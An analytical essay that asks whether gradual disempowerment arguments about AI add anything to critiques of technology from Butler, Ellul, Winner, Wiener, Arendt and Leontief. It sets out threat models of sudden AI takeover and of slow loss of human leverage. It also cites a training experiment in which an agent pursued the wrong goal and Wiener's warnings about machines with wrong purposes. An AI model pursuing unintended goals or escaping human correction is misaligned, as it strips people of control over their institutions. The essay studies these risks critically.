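# What gradual disempowerment arguments add to older critiques of technology

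## What is being compared, and what would count as new

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose control of their economy, culture and governments step by step, as artificial intelligence takes over the roles that made those systems depend on people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, outlined a slow loss of this kind in 2019, and Jan Kulveit and co-authors named the claim in a 2025 paper. By October 2026 it had reached general news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* cited a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

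*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for newcomers by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, outlines a scenario in which adopting AI succeeds at first. A financial firm installs AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its rivals copy it because it prospers. Politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, and their opponents hire the same help. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the software behind key public services well enough to alter it. The systems pursue measures of success that match human welfare imperfectly, but signs that the whole arrangement is drifting away from what is good for people appear only at this point.

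The better-known fear is a sudden takeover. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that AI substantially surpassing people in every capacity would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with methods like today's is human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that severe loss of control of this active kind requires AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed with the access they need to do it. In a footnote, the report distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control decays.

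Gradual disempowerment is a passive form of loss of control, and it can happen without AI systems having a harmful propensity. In an 80,000 Hours interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, host Rob Wiblin called the claim slightly counterintuitive because humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow the instructions of whichever group operates them. The claim is counterintuitive to readers who come to it from the literature on AI takeover, but it may sound familiar to readers of older books about technology.

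Those books expressed a fear that technology had slipped out of human direction. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) collected many such complaints and used the title phrase for the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people intend. He included the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Such critics often used "technology" to mean methods and organisations as well as machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates the turn from general approval to criticism to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, though Butler had begun to publish on the subject in 1863. In this report, "older technology critique" means writing from 1863 to about 2004 that warned of technology escaping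 human direction or making people unnecessary.

Gradual disempowerment arguments may be older critiques of technology with new examples. Their defenders can point to three things that the older critiques supposedly lacked: competition among AI agents, AI systems with aims of their own, and the loss of the leverage that people have because others need them.

### Terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines alignment as making or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. That definition is too narrow for this report because the gradual disempowerment argument concerns companies and ministries as much as software. Here, alignment means the degree to which a system, whether an AI or an institution, does what people want. Under this wider definition, every AI system in an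 economy could, without contradiction, do exactly what its operator wants while the economy as a whole serves the public badly.

Under the Singapore definition, an AI agent can plan how to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. A program that finds suppliers, negotiates a price and pays them is an agent in this sense, but one that only answers a question about suppliers is not.

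Leverage is the bargaining power people have because others need something they can supply or withhold. Work is the obvious example, but taxes, obedience and attention also count. Leverage is different from a right. A nurse and a retired patient may have the same vote in a local election, but only the nurse can close a ward by going on strike.

The last term, structural risk, comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts had tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody does harm with it, and accident, where it behaves as nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to one agent who could have reduced the danger by acting better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing one agent's behaviour sometimes barely affects the risk, because the danger lies in the incentives and competition that everybody faces. With an avalanche, they suggested,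 it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates the claim because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

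Their more recent example involves competition. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

### The three supposed additions

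Older critiques of technology already discuss competition. Winner quotes Heisenberg's argument that nations without a scientific tradition had to take up science and engineering because the nations that had them had grown so strong. But those competitors are groups of people, who could in principle agree to stop. A contest in which machines themselves compete might be new. In such a contest, agents trade with other agents and displace them, and those that gain resources multiply whether or not any person prefers them.

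The case for AI aims is harder to state fairly. Winner reports that the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines could develop a volition of their own, which was reasonable for the machines Kateb knew. But an aim can be a stable tendency to steer towards some outcome, without any volition, and training can produce such a tendency without anyone choosing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. This is a long way from seeking power. It is also unclear why gradual disempowerment should need AI aims, since its best-known formulation allows the machines to be obedient. Only some versions of the argument use them.

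Another supposed addition, about leverage, is that institutions stop depending on people. A common complaint in the older critique is that people come to depend on machines. In one form Winner describes, individuals must use the apparatus around them to survive. The two are easy to confuse but have different consequences. An engineer may be unable to live without electricity and still have a good deal of power over the electricity company, as long as the company needs engineers to run the grid. Her position becomes weak when the company no longer needs engineers but she still needs electricity. This looks like the most distinctive of the three additions, but it relies on a large assumption, that institutions treated people well largely because they needed them.

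### What newness could mean

Suppose a town of a few thousand people depends on one paper mill. The mill needs several hundred workers, so its owners bargain with the union, help pay for the clinic to keep workers healthy, and stay on good terms with the council, which collects most of its taxes from mill workers. Then the owners automate, and a dozen technicians run the mill from another city. The union has no workers left to call out on strike, the owners see no reason to support the clinic, and the council now depends on the mill's property tax. When the owners ask to draw more water from the river, the council agrees. Nobody wished the town any harm, and the machines have no aims.

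Suppose someone writes a pamphlet about the town and says it contains something the townspeople's grandparents did not know. That could mean at least four things.

The pamphlet might add a step to the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes, each one stated, that leads from a starting condition to an outcome. Perhaps the owners use an AI agent to speed up permits, and the agent moves their advertising money out of the local newspaper because permits come faster in towns where nobody reports on the council. The grandparents' story did not include that step. Merely replacing "the machine" with "AI" in an older author's argument would not add a step.

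Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the recent scenarios include enough social mechanisms, meaning recurrent causal processes through which actors, institutions and meanings shape how people adopt a technology and what follows from it. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios largely repeat technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In the two scenarios that Jedlička examines closely, one of which is the 2025 paper, every feedback makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If so, the scenarios share the older critique's determinism as well as its theme.

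Alternatively, the pamphlet might repeat an old step whose conditions can now be met. The grandparents may well have said that the town would be finished if the mill ever ran without workers. They were right, but it had no practical importance then because no mill could do so. Once machinery makes it possible, people have more reason to worry, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. An argument that is new only in this way deserves attention, but its author should not get credit for the idea.

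A third possibility is that someone has made an old idea precise enough to test. "The less they need us, the worse they will treat us" is too loose to fail. A claim that the clinic closes once the mill employs fewer than some stated number of people could turn out false. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attempts something similar with a formal model of bargaining between humans and an AI. Humans in the model have two sources of leverage, the first of which ends when the AI no longer needs them. Without alignment, the arrangement leaves humans above their baseline only if

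leverage from the first source + leverage from the second source > *x*<sub>h</sub>,

where *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share of resources that humans need. As the AI's bargaining power grows, it concedes only what will keep people doing what they are already doing. All this sounds like the grandparents with symbols. But *x*<sub>h</sub> is not fixed. It falls as the AI raises the productivity of the resources in human hands, so people who have lost most of their leverage might still have enough, and the loose version of the idea gave no hint of that. The model shows what follows from its assumptions. Whether any actual economy satisfies them is a further question, though at least it is now a definite one.

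Finally, the pamphlet might combine old steps in a new way. Everyone in the town knew that automation eliminates jobs, that councils listen to large taxpayers and that young people leave when there is no work. Together, these facts leave dismissed workers with little recourse. They would ordinarily turn to the council, but it depends on the mill's taxes and won't risk offending it. Voters could replace the council, but many of the angriest have moved away. 80,000 Hours argues on a larger scale that if the economy stops serving people, government is more likely to stop serving them too, because powerful economic actors have historically influenced governments. This kind of newness is easy to claim, since anyone can set two old worries side by side. The combination adds something when it predicts an outcome that the separate steps do not, such as a town that cannot recover.

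An important limit of the town as a model is that its people can leave, and they belong to a country whose government still needs the work and taxes of people elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment concerns a world in which there may be nowhere else to go and no government that still needs people's work and taxes.

### Four questions for each text

Writers as far apart as Butler and Kulveit do not use the same vocabulary, so a comparison of their arguments needs some fixed questions:

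1. What drives the change?
2. Do the machines have aims?
3. Why did people have influence before?
4. Why can they not reverse course?

There are three recurring answers to the question of what drives technology: it drives itself, particular people drive it, or competition pushes everyone along. Seymour Melman, another sceptic whom Winner quotes, took the second view of weapons, arguing that men may be captives, but only of other men. The answer affects the remedy, because people can be voted out or sued, whereas a structural risk calls for many parties to change course together.

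How much a text borrows from the takeover story depends on whether it assumes the machines have aims. If they have none, better-behaved AI would not solve the problem, and the institutions have to change instead. An argument that relies on aims must explain where they come from and why nobody corrects them.

Many writers skip the third question and lament a loss of control without establishing that people had it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and getting goals, and on that definition it has long been possible for individuals and groups to lose some control without superintelligence. The people of a mill town, for example, never ran the mill. If they had influence because the owners needed their labour, automation directly removes the source of that influence, but if it came from law or custom, the writer needs to explain how automating the mill would weaken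 that law or custom.

The fourth question is whether disempowerment would be temporary or permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, where 0 is no meaningful agency and 1 is strong, effective influence. It measures people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose that influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Automation alone, however extensive, does not meet the second condition. Jedlička's objection is strongest here, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and a public that expects to become powerless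 may organise while it still has something to withhold. An author who thinks such efforts would fail has to explain what would defeat them.

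## 1863 to 1977: Butler, Ellul and Winner on technology that escapes direction

In 1863, when one of the most impressive machines was a steamship, Samuel Butler thought it might already be too late to resist machinery. He was farming sheep in New Zealand, and a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his argument, *Darwin Among the Machines*, as a letter to the editor under the pen name Cellarius. The letter described machinery as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* tentatively credits the botanist Asa Gray with first comparing machines to living things, in 1860, and identifies at least three authors in the following twenty years who wrote at length about machines that evolve and reproduce.

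In Butler's account, machines evolve through selection for their usefulness to people. Buyers keep the machines that serve them and abandon the rest, so watches may one day make clocks extinct. This process doesn't require machines to want to spread, and the machines Butler imagines as future rulers have no ambition, only the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". Their supremacy consists largely in people spending more and more of their lives tending them.

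Butler also explained why people could expect decent treatment. Machines depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, so people would live as horses and dogs do, captive but on the whole kindly treated. This protection would last "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Butler thought that day was remote but possible, because people wanted nothing more than machines that make machines, and machinery was already helping to make machinery.

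Butler's account contains much of the argument about leverage, including the condition under which leverage fails. But he describes dependence between two species, and does not ask what an employer or a government would do once it could manage without its people. In his account, the machines' dependence on us also secures only kind treatment, since they gain the upper hand while they still need us. The horse turned out to be a poor example even of kind treatment. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, after engines had taken over their work.

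Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. He does not explain there why it would be impossible, but a fictional professor in his novel *Erewhon* gives two reasons. The first is that without any machines at all, even knives and levers, people would die out within weeks. The second is that machines cannot compete with one another, so people do it for them, and whoever neglects the better machine falls behind those who adopt it. The professor's countrymen nonetheless destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and civil wars then nearly ruin the country. Butler was at least half joking, and another Erewhonian author replies that machines are merely extra limbs.

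Jacques Ellul shifted the focus of the argument from machines to methods. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, Ellul (1964) wrote about "technique", by which he meant all the methods, in every field, that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient of their time. Police work, vocational guidance and sport all have their techniques, and a filing system is as good an example as a steam hammer.

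Ellul's argument starts with a choice between two methods, which is settled once somebody has measured both. B.W.D. Heystee, whose own argument about AI is discussed below, likens the choice to determining whether four is greater than three. The better method succeeds, which leads people to apply the same approach elsewhere, but it also creates new problems. Productive machinery requires new methods of selling. Factories bring workers into cities, which then need planning, and mass amusement to make them tolerable. Schools have to train the people who will run all this. Each step is a reasonable response to a problem that an earlier step caused, but nobody chooses the overall result.

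In Ellul's view, technique itself drives the change. He often writes as if technique had a will, but this is a figure of speech, and his argument does not require machines to have aims. His account of why people once had influence is quite different from Butler's, and does not depend on anyone needing peasants' labour or fearing that they would withhold it. Before the late eighteenth century, techniques were few, local and slow to spread, and they were subordinate to customs that had other purposes. People could adapt the techniques without much thought.

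Ellul sees no prospect of reversal: "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He considers two ways out. Technicians might build devices to manage the other devices, such as the "thinking machines" of his day, but he regards these as only more technique. Or society might rediscover what it wants technique for. Ellul expects that technicians would take over this task too, by measuring human needs, and would leave out whatever does not lend itself to mathematics. This is close to a worry about proxies (measurable stand-ins for what people really want) in the recent literature.

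Some early readers thought Ellul had overstated his case. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's idea of technique was too broad. A more specific difficulty is that four is greater than three only after someone has decided what to count. A hospital that minimises its cost per patient will choose different methods from one that minimises deaths, and no calculation of efficiency settles which it should minimise. Ellul might reply that people now count whatever is easiest to count. That is often true, but it is a claim about people's habits, which can change.

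Winner's *Autonomous Technology* is more careful on this point because it describes how ends change. In a process Winner calls reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Mars Hill Audio, an audio magazine that features the book, links this theme to Ellul and to the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton wrote that technique turns means into ends until "know-how" acquires an ultimate value.

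Suppose a school board wants children to write well and buys a system that marks essays on spelling and sentence length. Teachers start teaching what it scores. Ten years later, the board's own policy defines good writing as long, correctly spelled sentences, and a parent who objects seems to be objecting to good writing. Winner thought that large technical organisations behave similarly on a bigger scale. They look for missions to fit the equipment they already have, promote the needs they serve, and influence the agencies meant to regulate them. He also described drift, in which unintended consequences pile up faster than anyone can understand or correct them.

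Winner gives no single answer to what drives technology, and his account does not require machines to have a will. He is also less inclined than Ellul to suppose that people were once in charge, remarking that medieval Europe was arguably already a sophisticated technological society of a certain sort. He ends with a modest proposal, which he calls "Luddism as epistemology", that people should take some technologies apart, or do without them for a while, to learn what they have come to depend on. This proposal would make little sense if he thought people could not regain the ability to direct technology.

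### Why a society could not simply decline

None of the three accounts requires anyone to be malicious or foolish. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes Winner's proposal to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?", which asks whether certain conditions prevail regardless of the character of the people in office. Each step can be locally sensible, as when a buyer prefers a watch to a clock, an engineer picks the faster process, or a school board wants its essays marked on time. The gradual disempowerment argument keeps this pattern largely unchanged.

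Gradual disempowerment arguments also take from older critiques the idea that reversal is difficult, which the earlier writers explain in different ways. Butler says people would starve without their machines. Ellul says they cannot remove one technique without disturbing the others that rely on it. Winner says people may no longer want to go back, because what they want has changed.

These arguments explain why a society cannot give up technology it already depends on, but not why it must keep adopting more. A town that would starve without its railway can still refuse an airport. Ellul comes closest to explaining continued adoption when he argues that every technique leaves problems that only another technique can solve, but people often live with unsolved problems. For generations, the Old Order Amish in the United States have considered new devices and rejected many of them.

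Winner at least saw that something was missing when he mocked studies that trace a technology's effects and then conclude that it is up to mankind to decide. "Poor mankind", he wrote, was left "holding the bag". No central body makes decisions for mankind, but the lack of one does not explain why so many separate decisions should come out the same way.

Filling this gap with the momentum of technology itself invites the charge of technological determinism. Critics object that money and political interests drive invention. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), a sympathetic account of Ellul's sociology, concedes that Ellul tends to play down the role of business and government. The early electronic computer ENIAC, for instance, was developed because the American military needed artillery calculations in the Second World War. Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, granted that there is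 "an obvious wisdom" in looking to the social and economic system around a device, and called this view an antidote to naive determinism.

Technological development can also be less fixed than Ellul suggests, even in his own examples. He held that atomic research had to pass through the bomb before it could lead to industrial power. Yet physicists in Chicago ran a working reactor in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas collects surprising cases in which premodern societies took different technological paths, and argues that they should lead us to expect a wider range of workable paths than we naively assume. Maas also questions whether such cases tell us much about the modern world.

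In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued that the determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. In his account, people make choices about technology at small scales, but across the whole world and over long periods, military and economic competition limits which choices survive. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

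Suppose a dozen neighbouring states are each free to decide whether to build railways, and three refuse for good reasons. When war comes, the states with railways can bring an army to the border in days. One of the three loses a province, another hurriedly lays track, and the third, behind high mountains, carries on as before. A century later, nearly every state has railways. Historians can rightly say both that people in each state made real decisions, with debates about routes and ownership, and that the spread of railways across the continent was to be expected.

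Butler's *Erewhon* ends with the third case. Mountains protect the country, but the narrator gets home to England and plans to return in an armed steamer and ship the inhabitants to sugar plantations in Queensland. Japan had faced a real threat of this kind in 1853, when American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived to demand that it open its ports. Japan's first railway opened in 1872, the year the novel appeared. The Amish are not a counterexample, because another society's army protects them.

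Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* provides some statistical support for the mechanism. They note that states rely overwhelmingly on technology from abroad, and so differ in how intensively they use it. They argue that leaders promote adoption to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. In data covering about two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power in the international system was less concentrated, which is when one would expect rivalry to be sharper. This finding concerns the speed of adoption and does not show that any particular technology was bound to appear. Leaders in the theory also still have to choose their policies.

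Competition explains, better than anything in Ellul, why a society that saw the danger might go on regardless. It could decline a technology, but only by putting itself at a disadvantage to its neighbours. The explanation also has the merit of definite limits, since the pressure should weaken where rivals are few, or where they can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. The idea was not wholly new in 2015, because Butler's professor had already warned that those who neglect the better machine fall behind. Dafoe specified the scale at which the claim should hold. In his account, the competitors are still states and companies that people run.

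Dafoe's mechanism of competition can explain why a society does not stop, but not whether its people end up with less influence. Competition favours whatever makes a state rich and strong. For much of the last two centuries that included large numbers of healthy, literate workers and soldiers, so a government that feared its neighbours had reason to build schools. The same pressure could work against the public if a state's strength came to depend on something else.

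Another explanation, which does not require rivals, is that people believe technology cannot be stopped. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A minister who is sure that a technology is coming anyway will not try hard to prevent it. If many ministers think so, the forecast comes true largely because they believe it, and a good argument might help change that.

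### Whether it has already happened

If Ellul was right, warnings about a future loss of control come too late. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, draws exactly this conclusion and directs it at the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, both of whom warn of AI systems that might escape control. For Heystee, something is out of control when it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

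1. Modern society pursues maximum efficiency.
2. Efficiency is a technical end, and people did not arrive at it by reflecting on how they want to live.
3. Such reflection no longer has much effect on which methods society adopts.
4. Therefore technology is already out of control.

Heystee declines to call technique "rogue", because a rogue machine would oppose us and technique does not. People learn at school and at work to want what an efficient society can provide, so they take part willingly. Heystee therefore argues that Bostrom and the Center are wrong to look for an identifiable machine that somebody might confine or switch off, because the drive to efficiency is spread through the whole of society. They also assume that people can still steer development and that the danger lies in the future. Heystee does not dismiss their concern about superintelligent AI, and defers to them on how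 likely such AI is, but objects that the concern distracts from the present.

Much of this would also apply to the gradual disempowerment argument, because people cannot gradually lose control if they have none now. But that argument at least does not involve a single rogue machine.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises, which show at most that society is not arranged to serve purposes that people chose after reflection. Heystee's definition requires something that acts *against* human interests or purposes, and a society that fails to reflect on its purposes can still supply clean water. To support the conclusion, Heystee would need an account of people's interests apart from the wants that technique has given them. Heystee also acknowledges in a footnote that, for Ellul, enough individual acts of resistance might change society's direction in some unforeseeable way, which is hard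 to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be redirected.

But the best reply is that the system Ellul describes, though nobody controls it, still needs people to run it. Heystee observes that technique exists only as people practise it or machines carry it out, and that the technological society trains accountants, physicians, factory workers and bureaucrats to keep it going. According to Elwell, Ellul used the term "human techniques" for propaganda, advertising, counselling and entertainment, among other things, and thought them essential because they fit people to work and live in the system. Even the weary man Ellul describes coming home from his job, with no control over his own life, has spent the day in surroundings designed to reduce his fatigue. An employer who could do without workers would have no reason to take such trouble over them.

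Ellul could answer that people trained so thoroughly will never use their power. In May 1968, fourteen years after his book came out in France, millions of French workers went on strike, and the minimum wage rose by about a third. The strike did not change the direction of technical society, so it did not refute Ellul. But the workers could withhold their labor, and the government and employers had to bargain with them.

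Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964. The speaker, whom he does not name, was the student activist Mario Savio. Savio described the university, which could not run without students, as a machine. He told the crowd to put their bodies on its gears and levers, and to let its owners know that unless the students were free, it would "be prevented from working at all".

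## 1950 to 2004: machine purposes, machine competitors and people no longer needed

Sixteen years before Savio's speech, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described machines that would make a threat like Savio's fail. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), which Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* quotes, he wrote that automatic machines would give humanity mechanical slaves, and that people who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions. Wiener thought the dominance of machines, which Butler had imagined as a metaphor, had become an immediate problem.

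Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, repeated the argument for general readers and called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Suppose a factory pays an inspector 60 dollars a week to pick out faulty valves, and a machine that does the job equally well becomes available for 20. The inspector is as good at the job as before, but would have to accept 20 dollars a week to keep it, even if that is too little to feed a family. Joining a union will not help much. The inspector still has the right to strike, but while a strike ordinarily hurts an employer by stopping production, here it only makes the machine arrive sooner.

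Wiener expected machines to take over routine office work as readily as factory work, but not the corner grocery or garage, where the business is too small or the jobs too varied. He feared unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He thought industrialists would not prevent it, because any one of them could take a quick profit and get out before the crash. The 1948 introduction contains perhaps the plainest early statement of how workers would lose their leverage: once machines can do such work, an average person will have nothing to sell that anybody would pay for. Wiener proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling. In 1949 he warned the United Automobile Workers in a letter to its president, Walter Reuther. By the time he revised the 1950 book, two large meetings with business managers had made him less pessimistic, because many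 of the managers seemed aware of their obligations to society. He did not explain what would make them meet those obligations once they no longer needed the workers.

### An income without a job

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about the same machines. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the car worker James Boggs, and Gerard Piel of *Scientific American*, who had found Ellul's idea of technique too broad. They called the combination of computers with self-regulating machinery "cybernation". They argued that a job both produces goods and gives a family its claim on goods that other people produce. Cybernated factories could make enough for everybody with few workers, but people without wages could not buy the output. Some factory capacity would then stand idle, and still more workers would lose their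 jobs.

The committee thought this had already begun. It reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts. The committee therefore proposed to break the link between jobs and income by giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

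A guaranteed income would give people money but nothing to withhold. The committee came close to noticing this when it observed that displaced workers were becoming dependent on minimal government payments, described the unemployed as "voiceless", and wanted trade unions to organise them. But it did not say what organised unemployed people could refuse to do. It relied instead on democratically controlled planning agencies, and expected abundance to strengthen democracy because people freed from dull work would have time to be citizens. That may be right, but it assumes that a government would keep answering to people whose work it no longer needed. Research on rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, bears on this assumption.

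The forecast failed. American unemployment fell from above 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and private employers did much of the hiring. The committee had overestimated what the machines of its day could do, so events did not test its claim about what would follow if machines could do nearly everything. Robert Theobald, an economist who had signed the memorandum, made a point in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that became more important later. He wrote that a few people at computers could often control whole systems of machines, and that the newest machines could practically repair themselves.

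The economist Wassily Leontief replaced the slave with the horse. At first he used the comparison for a narrow purpose. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, criticised the usual measure of labour productivity, which divides total output by the number of workers or hours. Take a farm that harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with 100 horses, and some years later harvests the same amount with tractors and 10 horses:

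1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 tonnes per horse  
1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 tonnes per horse

Output per horse has risen tenfold, even though the farmer is about to sell the last of the horses. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers need workers.

In 1982 Leontief applied the comparison to people more directly. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes him as saying that machines had taken over the functions of human muscle and were beginning to take over those of the nervous system, and that labour might not remain the principal factor of production. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that the role of humans would shrink as the role of horses had shrunk before tractors replaced them entirely. In a longer passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, he argues that a machine can in principle replace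 any worker who follows specific instructions. He also rejected the rule that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another, which had not held for horses.

Employment in the United States nonetheless rose from about 100 million people in 1983 to about 160 million in 2024. As with the memorandum, this counts against Leontief's timing more than his reasoning, which applies only if machines can do almost any job. His comparison of workers to horses is weak because horses could not strike, vote or own property, so only their usefulness protected them. People have used their usefulness to obtain wages, and sometimes laws that protect them when they are not useful. Leontief's comparison shows how people's usefulness might end, but he did not discuss here whether governments would then keep those laws.

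### An army without soldiers

In *On Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1970) asked what a government needs from people. She used "power" for a group's ability to act together and "violence" for coercion that relies on implements, which up to a point can be carried out without many people. She argued that a government's weapons are always far superior to a crowd's, but that the advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use them. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. In the French crisis of May 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals in Germany. Arendt took the journey as evidence that he could not simply command them and needed their support, which he obtained with concessions. Even a totalitarian ruler, she argued, depends on secret police and their informers.

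Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might permit "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased. She drew on a forecast by the engineer M. W. Thring, who wrote in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. Arendt (1969) had already cited this forecast in *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the text. Thring was wrong about the date, but Arendt's claim is conditional and does not depend on it. Of the writers considered here, she states most clearly how a government could stop needing its people.

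Her argument has a weakness even with human armies, because the leverage she describes belongs first to soldiers, and the public shares in it only when soldiers are unwilling to shoot. In Beijing in May 1989, crowds blocked the army's first attempt to enter the city, and one general refused to lead his troops against them. About two weeks later the leadership sent in troops who did open fire. The people in the square had depended on the difficulty of finding willing soldiers, which the leadership overcame and a government with robot soldiers would not face.

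Even with the power to destroy anybody, Arendt's ruler would still need people to bring in harvests and repair power stations, so a population that cannot frighten its ruler may still be too useful to mistreat badly. To escape this constraint as well, the ruler would need both Arendt's robot soldiers and Wiener's automatic machines, a combination that neither writer described.

### Machines with the wrong purpose

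Arendt's robots do what the man with the button wants. Wiener had doubted in 1950 that machines would be so reliable, and he used two stories to explain why. He compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants wishes literally. A father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because its decisions need not be the ones we would have made, or ones we would accept. The agent that kept going to the coin's usual place after researchers had moved the coin is a small and harmless example of this second problem.

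Wiener extended the warning to institutions. He wrote that a corporation, an army or a government bureau that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is also a machine, though its parts are flesh and blood, and that it is just as liable to give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. This is close to the wide sense of alignment, which covers institutions as well as software. For example, if a railway company rewards managers for punctual trains, they may cancel late trains so that the delays don't count.

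In a 1951 talk that Information Age quotes, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", an idea he credited to *Erewhon*. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. That year he also told radio listeners that the prospect was remote but, as *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him, "not astronomically remote". Turing is an early source for the idea that machines might take over because they are more intelligent than people, but he does not say what the machines would want or why they would want control.

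Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made the warning more precise. People who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started should be quite sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, highlights his military example. If the rules for winning a war game differ from what a country wants, a machine that follows them may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

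The warning applies when a machine has the wrong purpose and people cannot interfere with it. If they could interfere, the wrong purpose would be a nuisance that somebody corrects. Wiener explained the inability to interfere mainly by speed. Just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before the brakes can work, people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had done it. Gradual disempowerment needs an explanation that doesn't depend on speed. The corporate board in the 80,000 Hours scenario has time to overrule its AI systems but cannot afford to.

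Wiener's machines also get their bad purposes from people who state them carelessly. Nothing in his account makes the machines seek money, allies or territory, so one with the wrong purpose keeps about as much influence as its owners gave it. Mechanical slaves and disobedient djinnees appear in the same book, but he never connected them or asked who could still correct the djinnee after most people had lost their bargaining power.

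### Dependence, an elite and Joy's reply

In 1995, under duress, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly published a manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. Starting at paragraph 172, the manifesto supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes two outcomes. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the system is too complicated for people to run and switching it off would be suicidal. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might kill the rest of humanity, let it die out through low birth rates, or keep people in comfort like domestic animals.

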